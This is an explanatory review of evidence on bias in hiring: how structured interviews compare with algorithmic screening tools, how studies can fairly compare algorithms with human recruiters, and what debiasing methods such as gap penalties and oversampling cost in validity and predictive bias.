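Two studies of "structured interviews" may describe quite different procedures. Michael Campion and colleagues list 15 components of structure. Some concern the questions, such as basing them on an analysis of the job and asking everyone the same ones. Others concern the evaluation, such as rating each answer separately, using scales with written examples for each score, taking notes and training the interviewers. Levashina and colleagues found that interviews in published research used about six of the 15 on average.

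The evidence on which components reduce group gaps is thin, but it mostly points to how interviewers score the answers. Levashina and colleagues looked for a reason the gaps had vanished after 1996. The number of components had not changed significantly, but the earlier studies had more often let interviewers rate candidates once at the end instead of after each question. A single final rating leaves more room for a general impression to affect the score. The team made this comparison after seeing the results, and other things about hiring had also changed, so the explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

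A 2004 experiment by Kutcher and Bragger, described in the same review, separated the two kinds of structure more directly. Compared with an unstructured interview, standard questions alone reduced the bias against overweight applicants, and adding standard scoring eliminated it. The result may not carry over to race or sex.

The kind of question may also affect the gap. In Huffcutt and Roth's meta-analysis, the group gap was 0.10 when interviewers asked what candidates had done and 0.20 when they asked what candidates would do in an imagined situation. The corrected gaps of 0.36 and 0.56 also come from interviews about past behaviour but are much larger than 0.10. Earlier screening could explain some of the difference.

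Structure also reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the influence of a candidate's manner. The correlation between interview ratings and nonverbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, was 0.40 in interviews with little structure and 0.30 in highly structured ones. For verbal tactics, such as self-promotion and flattery, it fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Small talk before the first question can also affect the result, since first impressions formed then predicted ratings in mock interviews and offers of real jobs.

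Whether the interviewer and candidate share a race or sex seems to matter less. Five studies of structured interviews, most with real applicants, found little or no effect, whether candidates faced one interviewer or a panel of up to four.

### How often employers use structure

Employers' accounts suggest that structured interviews are common. In a 2011 survey of 186 employers by XpertHR, a provider of personnel information, six in ten said they used structured interviews, nine in ten gave interviewers a set list of questions and seven in ten used a scoring system, according to Personnel Today.

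Studies of interviewers are less favourable. *Who Is Conducting “Better” Employment Interviews?* (Roulin, Bourdage and Wingate, 2019) cites a 2004 study in which only 20% of interviewers kept their questions highly consistent and 4% had highly standardised methods of evaluation. These figures do not necessarily conflict with the XpertHR survey, because an employer can have a scoring form that its managers use loosely, and having a list of questions is a much lower standard than asking every candidate the same ones. Standardised scoring, the rarer practice in the 2004 study, is the part of interview structure with the most evidence behind it.

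Many interviewers also lack formal training. Roulin and colleagues surveyed 131 interviewers hiring business students at a Canadian university, and 55% had received formal interview training. In the United States, 53% of employers say they lack standardised hiring practices, according to a University of Phoenix survey described in *Skills-based hiring was an HR mantra. Execution never followed* (Stoller, 2026). Nearly one in five employees outside human resources who often make hiring decisions receive no interview training.

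Fuller, Sesser and Leeds (2026) analysed 23,000 interview transcripts and found that interviewers often departed from the skills their employers had listed as priorities. They also returned to the same topics instead of covering new ones. For many employers, then, the realistic human baseline lies somewhere between the structured and unstructured interviews studied in research. HireVue's trained raters, who score recorded answers on set competencies, are much closer to structured interviewing than an ordinary hiring manager is.

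### What a tool could gain over each baseline

The correspondence studies indicate the most that a résumé-screening tool could gain by ignoring names. At the large employers that Kline and colleagues tested, removing the whole effect of the name, including anything else in the résumé that hints at race, could raise the contact rate for Black applicants from 23.0% to 25.1%, or 21 more contacts per 1,000 applicants. At the fifth of companies with the widest gaps, the gain would be about 50 per 1,000. Such a tool would not close gaps that come from differences in applicants' education or experience, which the studies did not measure because the fictitious applicants had equivalent résumés on average.

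For interviews and tests, the possible gain from a tool depends on the score gap of the procedure it replaces. Suppose a tool has a gap of 0.20 between white and minority applicants, and the employer sets the cut-off so that 100 of every 1,000 white applicants pass. If scores follow bell curves of equal spread, 69 of every 1,000 minority applicants will pass. The next table compares this with the result for each human or traditional procedure at an equally strict cut-off. The comparison is approximate because the sources do not all define the minority group in the same way.

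| Procedure the tool replaces | Gap (d) | Minority applicants who pass, per 1,000 | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 19 | +50 |
| Behavioural interview, higher corrected estimate | 0.56 | 33 | +36 |
| Behavioural interview, lower corrected estimate | 0.36 | 50 | +19 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.32 | 55 | +14 |
| Structured interview, usual estimate | 0.23 | 65 | +4 |
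| Structured interview, studies after 1996 | −0.01 | 102 | −33 |

The same tool would more than triple the number of minority applicants who pass if it replaced a cognitive test, but would make little difference if it replaced a typical structured interview. If it replaced interviews like those in the most recent studies, about a third fewer minority applicants would pass.

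## How can an algorithm be compared with human judges?

Published averages for human interviews cover many employers and kinds of applicant, so they give only a rough idea of what would change if one employer started using a tool to do its screening. A more reliable estimate requires a study in which people and the tool do the same task. The strongest studies randomly assign applicants to the different procedures, while the weakest compare figures from separate sources.

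### Random assignment

When an employer assigns applicants at random to a recruiter or an algorithm, the two groups differ only by chance. With enough applicants, any clear difference in who gets through comes from the procedure. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applications and selected roughly 800 whose estimated chance of a job offer was at least 10%. Each of the 800 had an even chance of being guaranteed an interview, and the company's usual screeners assessed the others among the 800. The screeners and the algorithm used the same résumés, and the interviewers did not know about the experiment.

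The usual screeners would have interviewed many of the 800 anyway, so Cowgill had to isolate the candidates whom only the algorithm wanted:

pass rate of the extra interviewees = rise in job offers ÷ rise in interviews

The guarantee raised the share of candidates interviewed from about 50% to about 80%. Of the extra interviewees, 37% passed, which implies about 11 more job offers per 100 candidates. However, no one lost an interview because of a low score, so the experiment can't show what happens when an employer lets an algorithm reject candidates.

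Randomising individual applicants works less well when they compete for a fixed number of places, because an extra interview for one person may mean that someone else loses the job. The company Cowgill studied avoided this problem by making an offer to everyone who passed. Other employers could randomise whole vacancies instead, but they would need a lot of them, because with only ten, one unusual job could determine the result.

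It also matters what the researchers randomise. *Better Together* (2025) randomly assigned 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed an AI interview, to recruiters who saw a report on that interview or to recruiters who did not. The researchers fixed the shortlist sizes in proportion to the number of candidates for each job, and the hiring manager did not know which group each applicant was in. The experiment therefore compares recruiters with and without an AI report, and no algorithm chose applicants by itself. Mallory Avery and others also tested AI as an aid to human evaluators, and found that showing them applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in their assessments.

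Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters then judged all the interviews, so the experiment tests AI as an interviewer, not as a judge of applicants. An article from the business school Chicago Booth quotes Jabarian as saying that reported gender discrimination was half as high with the AI interviewer. That figure comes from a survey of participants and does not measure a gap in scores.

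### Scoring the same candidates twice

Researchers can also have people and a tool score the same candidates, so that differences between candidates can't explain differences in their scores. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,019 job interviews. This design is easier to arrange than an experiment because the employer doesn't have to act on the tool's scores. For the same reason, it can't show how the tool's choices would have turned out.

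*Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reports that machine-learning scores agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, at a correlation of about 0.60. This is good evidence that a tool can stand in for a rater, but poor evidence that it is fair, because a tool that had learned the raters' prejudices would agree with them too. Agreement also doesn't show who is right when the raters disagree, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) warns against treating human agreement as the truth by default.

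The comparison is also misleading if the recruiters and the model work from different material. Suppose recruiters who watch video interviews score one group 0.30 standard deviations below another, and a model reading the transcripts produces a gap of 0.10. If the same recruiters would have produced a gap of 0.12 from the transcripts, then 0.18 of the 0.20 reduction comes from hiding the candidates' faces and voices, and the employer could get that much by giving its own staff the transcripts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems in general, recommends giving people and machines the same instructions, response format and tools.

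Shortlists of different sizes can make two equally biased judges look different. For example, recruiters and a model might both have a gap of 0.23 in their underlying judgements. The recruiters use a five-point scale and give 18% of the higher-scoring group the top mark, so the employer shortlists everyone with that mark. The model's scores have two decimal places, so the employer can set a cutoff that only 10% of that group pass. The impact ratio is then 0.70 for the recruiters and 0.65 for the model. To avoid this, researchers can select the same number of people from each judge's ranking, breaking ties at random and averaging over many draws. Cowgill dealt with unequal numbers by repeating the analysis with the algorithm limited to as many interviews as the human screeners.

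### Simulations on past applications

Researchers can make the comparison without an experiment by applying an algorithm to an employer's old applications and seeing whom it would have picked. Li, Raymond and Bergman did this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) for consulting, finance and data-science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Of the two algorithms they compared with the same recruiters, one would have lowered the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed and the other would have raised it. Such a result therefore applies only to the algorithm tested.

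A simulation can show fairly directly whom an algorithm would have chosen, but not how well those people would have done the job. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out, an employer observes job performance only for the people it hires. Suppose 100 applicants have almost identical résumés. A recruiter phones them all and hires 20, of whom 16 do well. A simulation that uses only the résumés would predict that 80% of the other applicants would have done well too. If the recruiter learned something useful on the phone, the true figure might be 30%, and the simulation would overestimate how many of the algorithm's choices from that group would have done well.

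*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases where the human decision-maker knew things that the data do not record. It derives only a range of possible answers for them. To get a single answer, it must assume that the recorded information accounts for whose outcomes are missing.

Li and colleagues had a similar problem, because they knew hiring outcomes only for applicants whom the company had interviewed. They tried three ways round it:

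- They looked only at interviewed applicants and checked whether those with high scores were hired more often than those with low scores.
- They estimated results for the others from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This assumes that the recruiters had no useful private information, which is plausible here because they saw largely the same résumés as the algorithm and did not meet the applicants.
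- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners were not spotting hidden quality.

By all three methods, the algorithms were better at finding people the company would hire. Because the methods rest on different assumptions, their agreement is more convincing than any single result. But the company's own interviewers decided who was hired, so the measure of success still includes any bias they had.

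### Before-and-after comparisons

An employer that adopts a tool can compare the gap between groups' selection rates before and after, but that gap may have been changing anyway. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, reports that the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The process was semi-automated throughout, with the agency's analysts searching a commercial platform and choosing the shortlists. If the agency had bought a new screening tool in 2020, the tool might have been credited with a trend that began earlier.

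A comparison group helps show how much of a change is due to the tool. If the gap falls by 3 points in offices that adopt a tool and by 2 points in similar offices that don't, the tool accounts for closer to 1 point of the fall than to 3, assuming the two sets of offices would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

### Name-swap tests and borrowed baselines

Name-swap tests give a clear answer to a narrow question. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an automated version that ranks each applicant and the altered versions against a job description, then compares the pairs on nine measures. It also corrects for the number of tests. Without this correction, nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would give at least one false alarm 37% of the time, even for a tool that ignored demographic signals completely.

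A name-swap test compares an algorithm with people only if recruiters judge the same altered applications, and most such tests examine only the tool. They also miss bias from other features and do not measure validity, so a tool that gave every applicant the same score would pass. Zhao and Wei make the wider point that each kind of evidence supports claims only up to a certain limit, and claims beyond that limit need new evidence.

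The weakest design compares the algorithm with a human figure taken from a study of different applicants and jobs, as Warden AI did for its fairness scores. Such a result can be a reason to run a direct comparison, but it can't replace one.

### When researchers guess who belongs to which group

Employers often have no record of applicants' race or sex, so researchers guess them from names or faces. Errors in the guesses usually make gaps look smaller. If an employer selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the true gap is 20 points and the impact ratio is 0.60. Now let the groups be equal in size and 15% of the guesses in each be wrong at random:

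measured rate for A = 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 30% = 47%

measured rate for B = 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 50% = 33%

The gap shrinks to 14 points and the ratio rises to 0.70, although the employer has treated everyone exactly as before.

In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested methods of estimating disparities on North Carolina's voter records, where voters state their own race. The true gap between Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular method, which estimates race from surname and address, gave a gap of 24.1 points. The team's improved method gave 48.5, but it assumes that surnames have no direct effect on the outcome, which is false when a recruiter discriminates by name.

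Guessing which group people belong to can also exaggerate a gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an invented lending example with 100 people in each of two groups. A rich neighbourhood contains 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one contains the rest. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group will find rates of 100% and 0%, turning a gap of 40 points into one of 100. The same could happen in hiring if a tool favoured certain postcodes and an auditor guessed race from them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows that data on surnames and locations are generally not enough to determine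 the true size of a disparity.

These errors may not cancel out when researchers compare a tool with people. If recruiters react only to the names on résumés, a researcher can correctly measure the racial gap in their decisions by estimating the probability of each applicant's race from the same names and weighting by those probabilities. This works because the estimate uses all the information about race that influenced the recruiters. But a tool that ignores names and scores work history may pick up racial differences that the names do not reveal, so the same method will tend to understate the tool's gap and make it look fairer than it is.

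### Gaps that reverse or cancel out

When a study finds that a tool gives women higher scores than recruiters do, the gap between men and women may have reversed rather than shrunk. If recruiters score women 0.20 standard deviations below men and a tool scores them 0.25 above, women's relative score rises by 0.45, but the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.25 and now favours women. The new gap may be justified if the women who applied would do the job better, but that is a question of predictive bias, which the size of the change doesn't measure. Readers therefore need to know how both the recruiters and the tool scored women relative to men.

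Impact ratios can conceal a change in which group is disadvantaged, because they divide by the highest selection rate, whichever group it belongs to. An employer that selects 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of 0.80, and so does a tool that selects 40% of men and 50% of women, so reports need to name the disadvantaged group each time.

Opposite gaps can also cancel out in an average. A tool that favours men by 0.30 in one job and women by 0.30 in another has an average gap of zero, although it treats men and women unequally in both jobs. In Galdón-Clavell's audit, overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women's impact ratio for shortlisting in mid-salary jobs was 0.786. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment in which leading AI models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. A single figure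 for race that combined Black men and Black women could hide part of that pattern.

Averaging the sizes of the gaps, regardless of direction, keeps opposite gaps from cancelling out, but it overstates bias in small samples. With 50 candidates in each group and no true difference, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Reporting each job and group separately, with a margin of error, is safer.

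### Why a smaller gap may not mean fairer judgement

A lottery among applicants would, on average, select each group at the same rate, but individual draws can be uneven. If an employer draws ten names from a large pool that is half men and half women, about a third of draws will contain at least seven of one sex. Over many draws, a lottery would have better impact ratios than almost any recruiter, even though it has no validity as a predictor of job performance.

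A poor assessment can act as a partial lottery. Adding random noise to a set of scores spreads them out, so the gap and the validity shrink by the same factor:

new gap = old gap ÷ √(1 + k)

new validity = old validity ÷ √(1 + k)

Here k is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the original scores within each group. Suppose an interview has a gap of 0.40 and a validity of 0.40. If the noise varies as much as the scores do, k is 1 and both figures fall to 0.28. At a cut-off that passes half of the higher-scoring group, the impact ratio rises from 0.69 to 0.78. A vendor whose tool produced these results could truthfully report a smaller gap, but the employer could have achieved the same reduction by adding random noise to the interview scores.

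The gap therefore has to be interpreted together with validity. If the gap falls while validity holds steady or rises, noise can't explain the change. If both fall in proportion, the tool may just be less precise. Campion similarly notes that scores consisting mostly of random error can't predict performance, however relevant the test looks.

Lower validity doesn't always mean worse judgement. If supervisors underrate a group, a tool that doesn't reproduce their bias may predict their ratings less accurately. Researchers can check this with outcomes that depend less on a supervisor's opinion, such as sales or error rates, where these exist.

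### Which human baseline?

Researchers disagree about what a hiring algorithm should be compared with. Cowgill argues for comparing it with the procedure the employer would otherwise use. Completely removing bias from an algorithm trained on ordinary company records may be very hard, but improving on an inconsistent recruiter may be easier, and rejecting an imperfect tool leaves applicants with that recruiter. The weakness of this standard is that a mediocre tool can look impressive at a company with careless, untrained recruiters.

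A well-run structured interview is harder for an algorithm to beat than an unstructured one. If a tool beats only unstructured interviews, the employer might do as well or better by training its staff. However, few employers can afford a trained interviewer for every applicant, and screening tools are used mostly at the stage with the most applicants. Campion's review covers studies that compare algorithms with highly trained raters, which is also a demanding standard, but most of those raters scored written applications or recorded answers rather than conducting interviews.

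Developers of game-based assessments often prefer to compare them with conventional tests. This is reasonable for an employer that would be replacing a cognitive test. But it is also the comparison in which the games most easily do well, and a good result does not show that a tool is less biased than a person.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer that wants to know what an algorithm would change needs to compare it with its current hiring procedure. One that wants the best way to improve also needs to compare it with the best alternative it can afford. A vendor that says its tool beats "human recruiters" in general needs to test it against a sample of recruiters like the ones employers use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications,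 how the researchers recruited them and how their test differed from the AI's. Hiring studies could report the same details with little extra work.

### A checklist for reading the evidence

1. Who were the human judges, how many were there, and what training did they have?
2. Did the people and the tool judge the same candidates, or did chance decide who went to which?
3. Did both have the same material and instructions?
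4. Did both select the same number of candidates, and how did the researchers break ties?
5. Did candidates state their own race and sex, or did someone guess?
6. Which group did each judge favour, and does the pattern hold for separate jobs and groups?
7. Did validity rise or fall, and could the measure of performance itself be biased?
8. Whose outcomes are missing, and what did the researchers assume about them?

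## How do developers reduce group differences, and what does it cost?

A developer who finds a gap between groups in a model's scores can try to shrink it before any employer uses the tool. The main worry is that changes that shrink subgroup differences also tend to lower validity, a problem known as the diversity–validity trade-off. Developers can change the data the model learns from, the way the model is fitted, or the finished scores. *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* (Hickman, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 328 articles on such methods. Computer scientists developed many of the methods without employment law in mind, and US employers probably can't use some of the most effective ones.

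### What US law allows

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting test scores on those grounds. For example, an employer can't compare applicants by their percentile within their own racial group. For most methods, the legal question is whether scoring an applicant requires data on that applicant's group.

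| Stage | Method | Needs the applicant's group when scoring? | Likely lawful for US hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect, copy or reweight examples from some groups | No | Yes |
| Data | Drop inputs that differ widely between groups | No | Yes |
| Data | Transform the inputs differently for each group | Yes | No |
| Fitting | Penalise the model for gaps between groups | No | Yes, though untested in court |
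| Fitting | Train a separate model for each group | Yes | No |
| Scores | Treat scores within a band as equal for everyone | No | Yes |
| Scores | Set a different cut-off for each group | Yes | No |

The table is based on Hickman and colleagues, who add that European law has similar bans. Some legal scholars think separate models could be lawful in the United States, but Hickman and colleagues strongly disagree. The restriction matters because separate models can both raise validity and reduce adverse impact. Score bands are lawful, but they don't reliably reduce adverse impact unless the employer also uses race or sex to choose among people within a band.

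Developers can use data on race and sex while building a model. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recommended that they make adjustments at this stage to reduce adverse impact, but the review found no case law to support the advice. That advice carries less weight now that the Justice Department has called disparate-impact liability unconstitutional. Developers also need to make any adjustment before applicants take the test, since the Supreme Court in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) restricted employers' freedom to discard results because of their racial pattern.

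### How a model can widen the gap it learns from

Rottman, Gardner and colleagues tested two methods that don't use an applicant's group at the time of scoring in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023). All five authors worked for HireVue, which uses one of the methods in its interview-competency models. The data were video interviews from 32,989 applicants for teaching posts at one US organisation. Human raters had assessed the interviews for the actual hiring decisions, in which no algorithm played a part.

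The team had performance ratings for 13,518 of the people the organisation hired, each a single score for the teacher's perceived quality. Black teachers' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below white teachers', and teachers aged 40 or over averaged 0.33 below younger ones. The gaps were smaller for Asian teachers (0.18) and Latino teachers (0.15) compared with white teachers, and for men compared with women (0.06).

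Software turned each transcript into 16,285 numbers. Most recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word, and 768 came from a language model that takes each word's context into account. The team fitted its models on 70% of the applicants and tested them on the other 30%. All the results below come from the test group.

Before any adjustment, the model's scores had a validity of 0.556 and a Black–white gap of 0.617 standard deviations, wider than the gap of 0.44 in the ratings it learned from. This can happen because a model's predictions vary less than the ratings. With a validity of 0.556, predictions typically spread only a little over half as widely, so the model's gap was equivalent to about 0.34 standard deviations of the ratings (0.617 × 0.556), or about three-quarters of the original gap. The gap was still wider relative to the spread of the model's scores, and that relative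 gap determines how many people from each group pass a cut-off.

In interviews, ordinary phrases can act as proxies for an applicant's group. Rottman and colleagues point out that if an employer's managers rate men lower than women, the phrase "my husband" could raise an applicant's score because it suggests that the applicant is a woman.

### Removing predictors

Vendors have long said that they remove inputs linked to race or sex. Rottman and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

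1. Train a model on all the predictors and score the applicants.
2. Find the highest-scoring group by race, by sex and by age, and measure the gap between it and each other group.
3. Calculate how much each predictor adds to each gap.
4. Calculate how much each predictor affects the scores overall.
5. Divide the first figure by the second.
6. Combine the results across all the gaps, giving more weight to the wider ones.
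7. Remove the 100 predictors with the highest totals, train a new model and repeat.

For the type of model used here, the ratio in step 5 is:

ratio = sign of w × (average in higher-scoring group − average in lower-scoring group) ÷ SD

Here w is the predictor's coefficient, the averages are the two groups' averages on that predictor, and SD is its standard deviation. The size of w appears in both the contribution to the gap and the overall effect, so it cancels out. A word that predicts performance well therefore gets no more protection than one that barely predicts it, if the groups differ equally in how often they use each word.

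Over 40 rounds, the team removed 4,000 predictors, about a quarter of the total. The Black–white gap fell from 0.617 to 0.073, but validity fell from 0.556 to 0.418.

### Penalising gaps during fitting

The other method, multipenalty optimisation, keeps every predictor and changes what the fitting procedure tries to minimise. The procedure looks for the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

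total = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ² + β Σₖ (mₖ − m)²

- yᵢ is the performance rating of person i, and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that person. The first term is therefore the usual squared error.
- wⱼ is the coefficient of predictor j, and α sets the strength of the usual penalty on large coefficients, which stops the model from fitting chance patterns. The team set α at 3,000.
- mₖ is the average prediction for group k, and m is the average for everyone.
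- β, which is zero or more, sets the strength of the penalty on group gaps.

Suppose two groups of equal size have average predictions of 2.4 and 2.0. Each is 0.2 from the overall average of 2.2, so the last sum is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Halving the gap would cut the sum to 0.02. Because the distances are squared, narrowing a wide gap by a given amount reduces the sum more than narrowing a small one by the same amount. The team penalised gaps by race, sex and age at the same time.

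The squared-error term can use data only from people with performance ratings, but the gap penalty can use data from all applicants whose group is known. This is an advantage in hiring, where most applicants never get a rating. The finished model doesn't need anyone's race, sex or age to score new applicants.

The next table shows the results as β increases. The average gap covers five comparisons: Black, Latino and Asian applicants with white applicants, older with younger, and men with women. The impact ratios are calculated from the Black–white gap, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread.

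| β | Validity | Average gap | Black–white gap | Impact ratio if half of white applicants pass | Impact ratio if a tenth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | −0.342 | −0.617 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | −0.235 | −0.412 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.521 | −0.138 | −0.240 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.501 | −0.071 | −0.128 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.488 | −0.036 | −0.071 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.482 | −0.020 | −0.046 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

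The penalty kept more validity than removing predictors did. At a Black–white gap of about 0.13, validity was 0.501 with the penalty and 0.443 with removal. The penalty can reduce a predictor's weight slightly and adjust thousands of others to compensate, while removal can only keep or discard each predictor.

The first reductions in the Black–white gap lowered validity the least. Cutting the gap from 0.62 to 0.41 lowered validity by 0.013, a loss small enough to be due to chance. Cutting it from 0.24 to 0.13, about half as large a reduction, lowered validity by 0.020. The unadjusted model is already tuned for accuracy, so small changes to its coefficients do little harm, but the harm grows as the model moves further from its original form.

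At β = 10, the Black–white gap was 88% smaller than at the start, and validity was 12% lower. Noisier scores alone can't explain the smaller gaps, because noise would have reduced validity in the same proportion.

These results cover one employer and one kind of job, and they come from a company that sells the method. The team used software to guess applicants' groups from names and video stills, with a reported accuracy of 87% for race, so the true gaps were probably somewhat wider. Most importantly for vendors' claims, the study compares the adjusted model with an unadjusted version. It doesn't report the gap in the human raters' scores for the same interviews, so it can't show that the adjusted model was less biased than the raters.

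### Weighting tests and rebalancing data

Psychologists were looking for better trade-offs between validity and group differences before anyone applied machine learning to interviews. In *Combining Predictors to Achieve Optimal Trade-Offs*, De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007) proposed a way to weight the tests an employer combines. A set of weights is Pareto-optimal if no other set improves validity without widening the gap between groups, or narrows the gap without lowering validity.

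For example, an employer might combine a cognitive test and an integrity test, each with a validity of 0.31. Sackett and colleagues reported average Black–white gaps of 0.79 for cognitive tests and 0.10 for integrity tests. If the two tests are uncorrelated, weighting them equally gives a validity of 0.44 and a gap of 0.63. Doubling the weight on the integrity test reduces the gap to 0.44 but lowers validity to 0.42. Doubling the weight on the cognitive test instead lowers validity by the same amount and increases the gap to 0.75, so an employer who cares about both aims would never choose it. The choice between the first two weightings depends on how much validity the employer will give up for a smaller gap.

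A 2014 study by Serena Wee and colleagues found that Pareto weighting could as much as double the proportion of minority hires without lowering expected performance. However, weights chosen to suit one sample usually work less well on new applicants. *Adverse Impact Reduction and Job Performance Optimization via Pareto-Optimal Weighting* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for estimating this loss.

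University researchers have since compared Pareto weighting with HireVue's penalty in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025). Their simulations varied the number of test scales, their validity, the size of the group gaps, the sample size and the share of minority applicants. Compared with conventional scoring, the penalty often gave similar validity and consistently lowered the risk of adverse impact. It did about as well as Pareto weighting, and better in very small samples (fewer than about 150 people) when the model used individual test items. Pareto weighting also became slow to compute with many predictors. The penalty again gave similar validity and a lower risk of adverse impact in six real assessment settings, which is stronger evidence than HireVue's results from a single employer.

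Changing the training data has worked less well. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) used data from 2,501 applicants to a service company. The models used interview transcripts, questionnaires or both to predict whether each applicant had passed the company's first screen. In the original data, the impact ratio relative to white applicants was 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

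The team added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants until their success rates in the training data equalled the white rate. It then tested the models on unaltered data, with half of all applicants passing. For the most accurate model, the ratio rose only from 0.715 to 0.747 for Black applicants and from 0.611 to 0.649 for Hispanic applicants, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. When the team gave the minority groups a success rate 1.4 times the white rate in the training data, the ratio for all non-white applicants rose by 0.10, to about 0.79, just short of the four-fifths threshold.

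Neither using artificial applicants instead of copies of real ones nor equalising the number of applicants from each group made much difference. The effect is probably small because the copies change how often the model sees certain answers, but not how the groups' answers differ. The study had no data on job performance. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the company's past decisions, so losing some of it may not make the model worse at finding good employees.

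### The cost in predictive bias

Validity is not the only possible cost. The oversampling experiment also appears in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, alongside a mathematical proof about models that reduce adverse impact. The proof concerns an ideal model with plenty of data. If an employer wants the best expected performance that is compatible with a required impact ratio, the ideal score for an applicant is:

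score = expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority group

The model calculates both quantities from the applicant's test results or answers. λ (lambda) is zero if the unadjusted model meets the required ratio. Otherwise, it is large enough for the adjusted model to meet it. The applicant's actual group doesn't appear in the formula, but the score includes a bonus for resembling minority applicants. It is an open question whether a court would see this as an adjustment based on race.

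The bonus can hurt some of the applicants it is meant to help. Suppose λ is 0.4 rating points. A white applicant whose answers suggest an 80% chance of being Black gains 0.32 points, while a Black applicant whose answers suggest a 20% chance gains only 0.08. The Black applicant may then lose a place that the unadjusted model would have given them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the adjusted model selected more minority applicants overall, but once the required impact ratio reached 0.7, it rejected more than 20% of the minority applicants whom the unadjusted model had selected.

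The bonus also creates predictive bias, because people with the same score no longer have the same expected performance. Zhang and colleagues found statistically significant predictive bias in about 90% of 4,320 simulation runs. They also found it in real data from a Fortune 500 company, where the groups' average performance differed by only 0.11 standard deviations. They conclude that machine learning can help find incremental improvements but is unlikely to solve adverse impact.

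Rottman and colleagues' results show how large the predictive bias can become. Hickman and colleagues give a simple approximation:

predictive bias ≈ gap in ratings − validity × gap in scores

At β = 10, Black teachers received ratings about 0.41 standard deviations (0.444 − 0.488 × 0.071) below those of white teachers with the same score, compared with a reported 0.13 at β = 0. As the gap in scores approaches zero, this predictive bias approaches the whole gap in ratings.

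This is compatible with Speer and colleagues' favourable results, because a model can keep most of its overall correlation with performance while its predictions become too high for one group and too low for another. Hickman and colleagues expect most employers to accept predictive bias in return for less adverse impact, since no statute addresses predictive bias.

### Correcting bias or discarding information?

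Whether predictive bias is a drawback depends on whether supervisors' ratings are accurate. If supervisors underrate Black teachers, a fair score should predict higher performance than the ratings show. If the ratings are accurate, adjusting scores in this way discards information about who will teach well. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but can't tell from their data which is true.

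The adjustment in Zhang and colleagues' formula could correct the problem. If interviewers rate group B 0.4 points too low, as in the earlier example, setting λ to 0.4 cancels the bias. If the interviewers were accurate, the same setting would add as much as 0.4 undeserved points. If half of a 0.4-point gap were bias and half were real, the right value would be 0.2. The best adjustment therefore matches the bias in the ratings, but a developer who sets β to reach a target impact ratio isn't estimating that bias.

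The loss of validity also depends on whether the gaps in ratings reflect bias. At β = 10, the correlation between Rottman and colleagues' model and the ratings had fallen by 0.07, but part of the original correlation came from reproducing the gaps between groups. If those gaps were entirely due to raters' bias, with every member of a group underrated by the same amount, the correlation with true performance would fall by only about 0.02, from about 0.51 to 0.49. This is a rough calculation from the published gaps and group sizes.

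Researchers could help settle the question with better evidence about performance, such as the progress of teachers' pupils, allowing for where the pupils started. If Black and white teachers whose pupils progress equally well get different ratings, the raters are probably biased. If the gap in progress is as wide as the gap in ratings, the ratings are more likely to reflect real differences, although those differences may come from the schools and classes teachers are assigned. Comparing teachers with similar classes in the same school would help to separate the effect of the teachers from the effect of their assignments.

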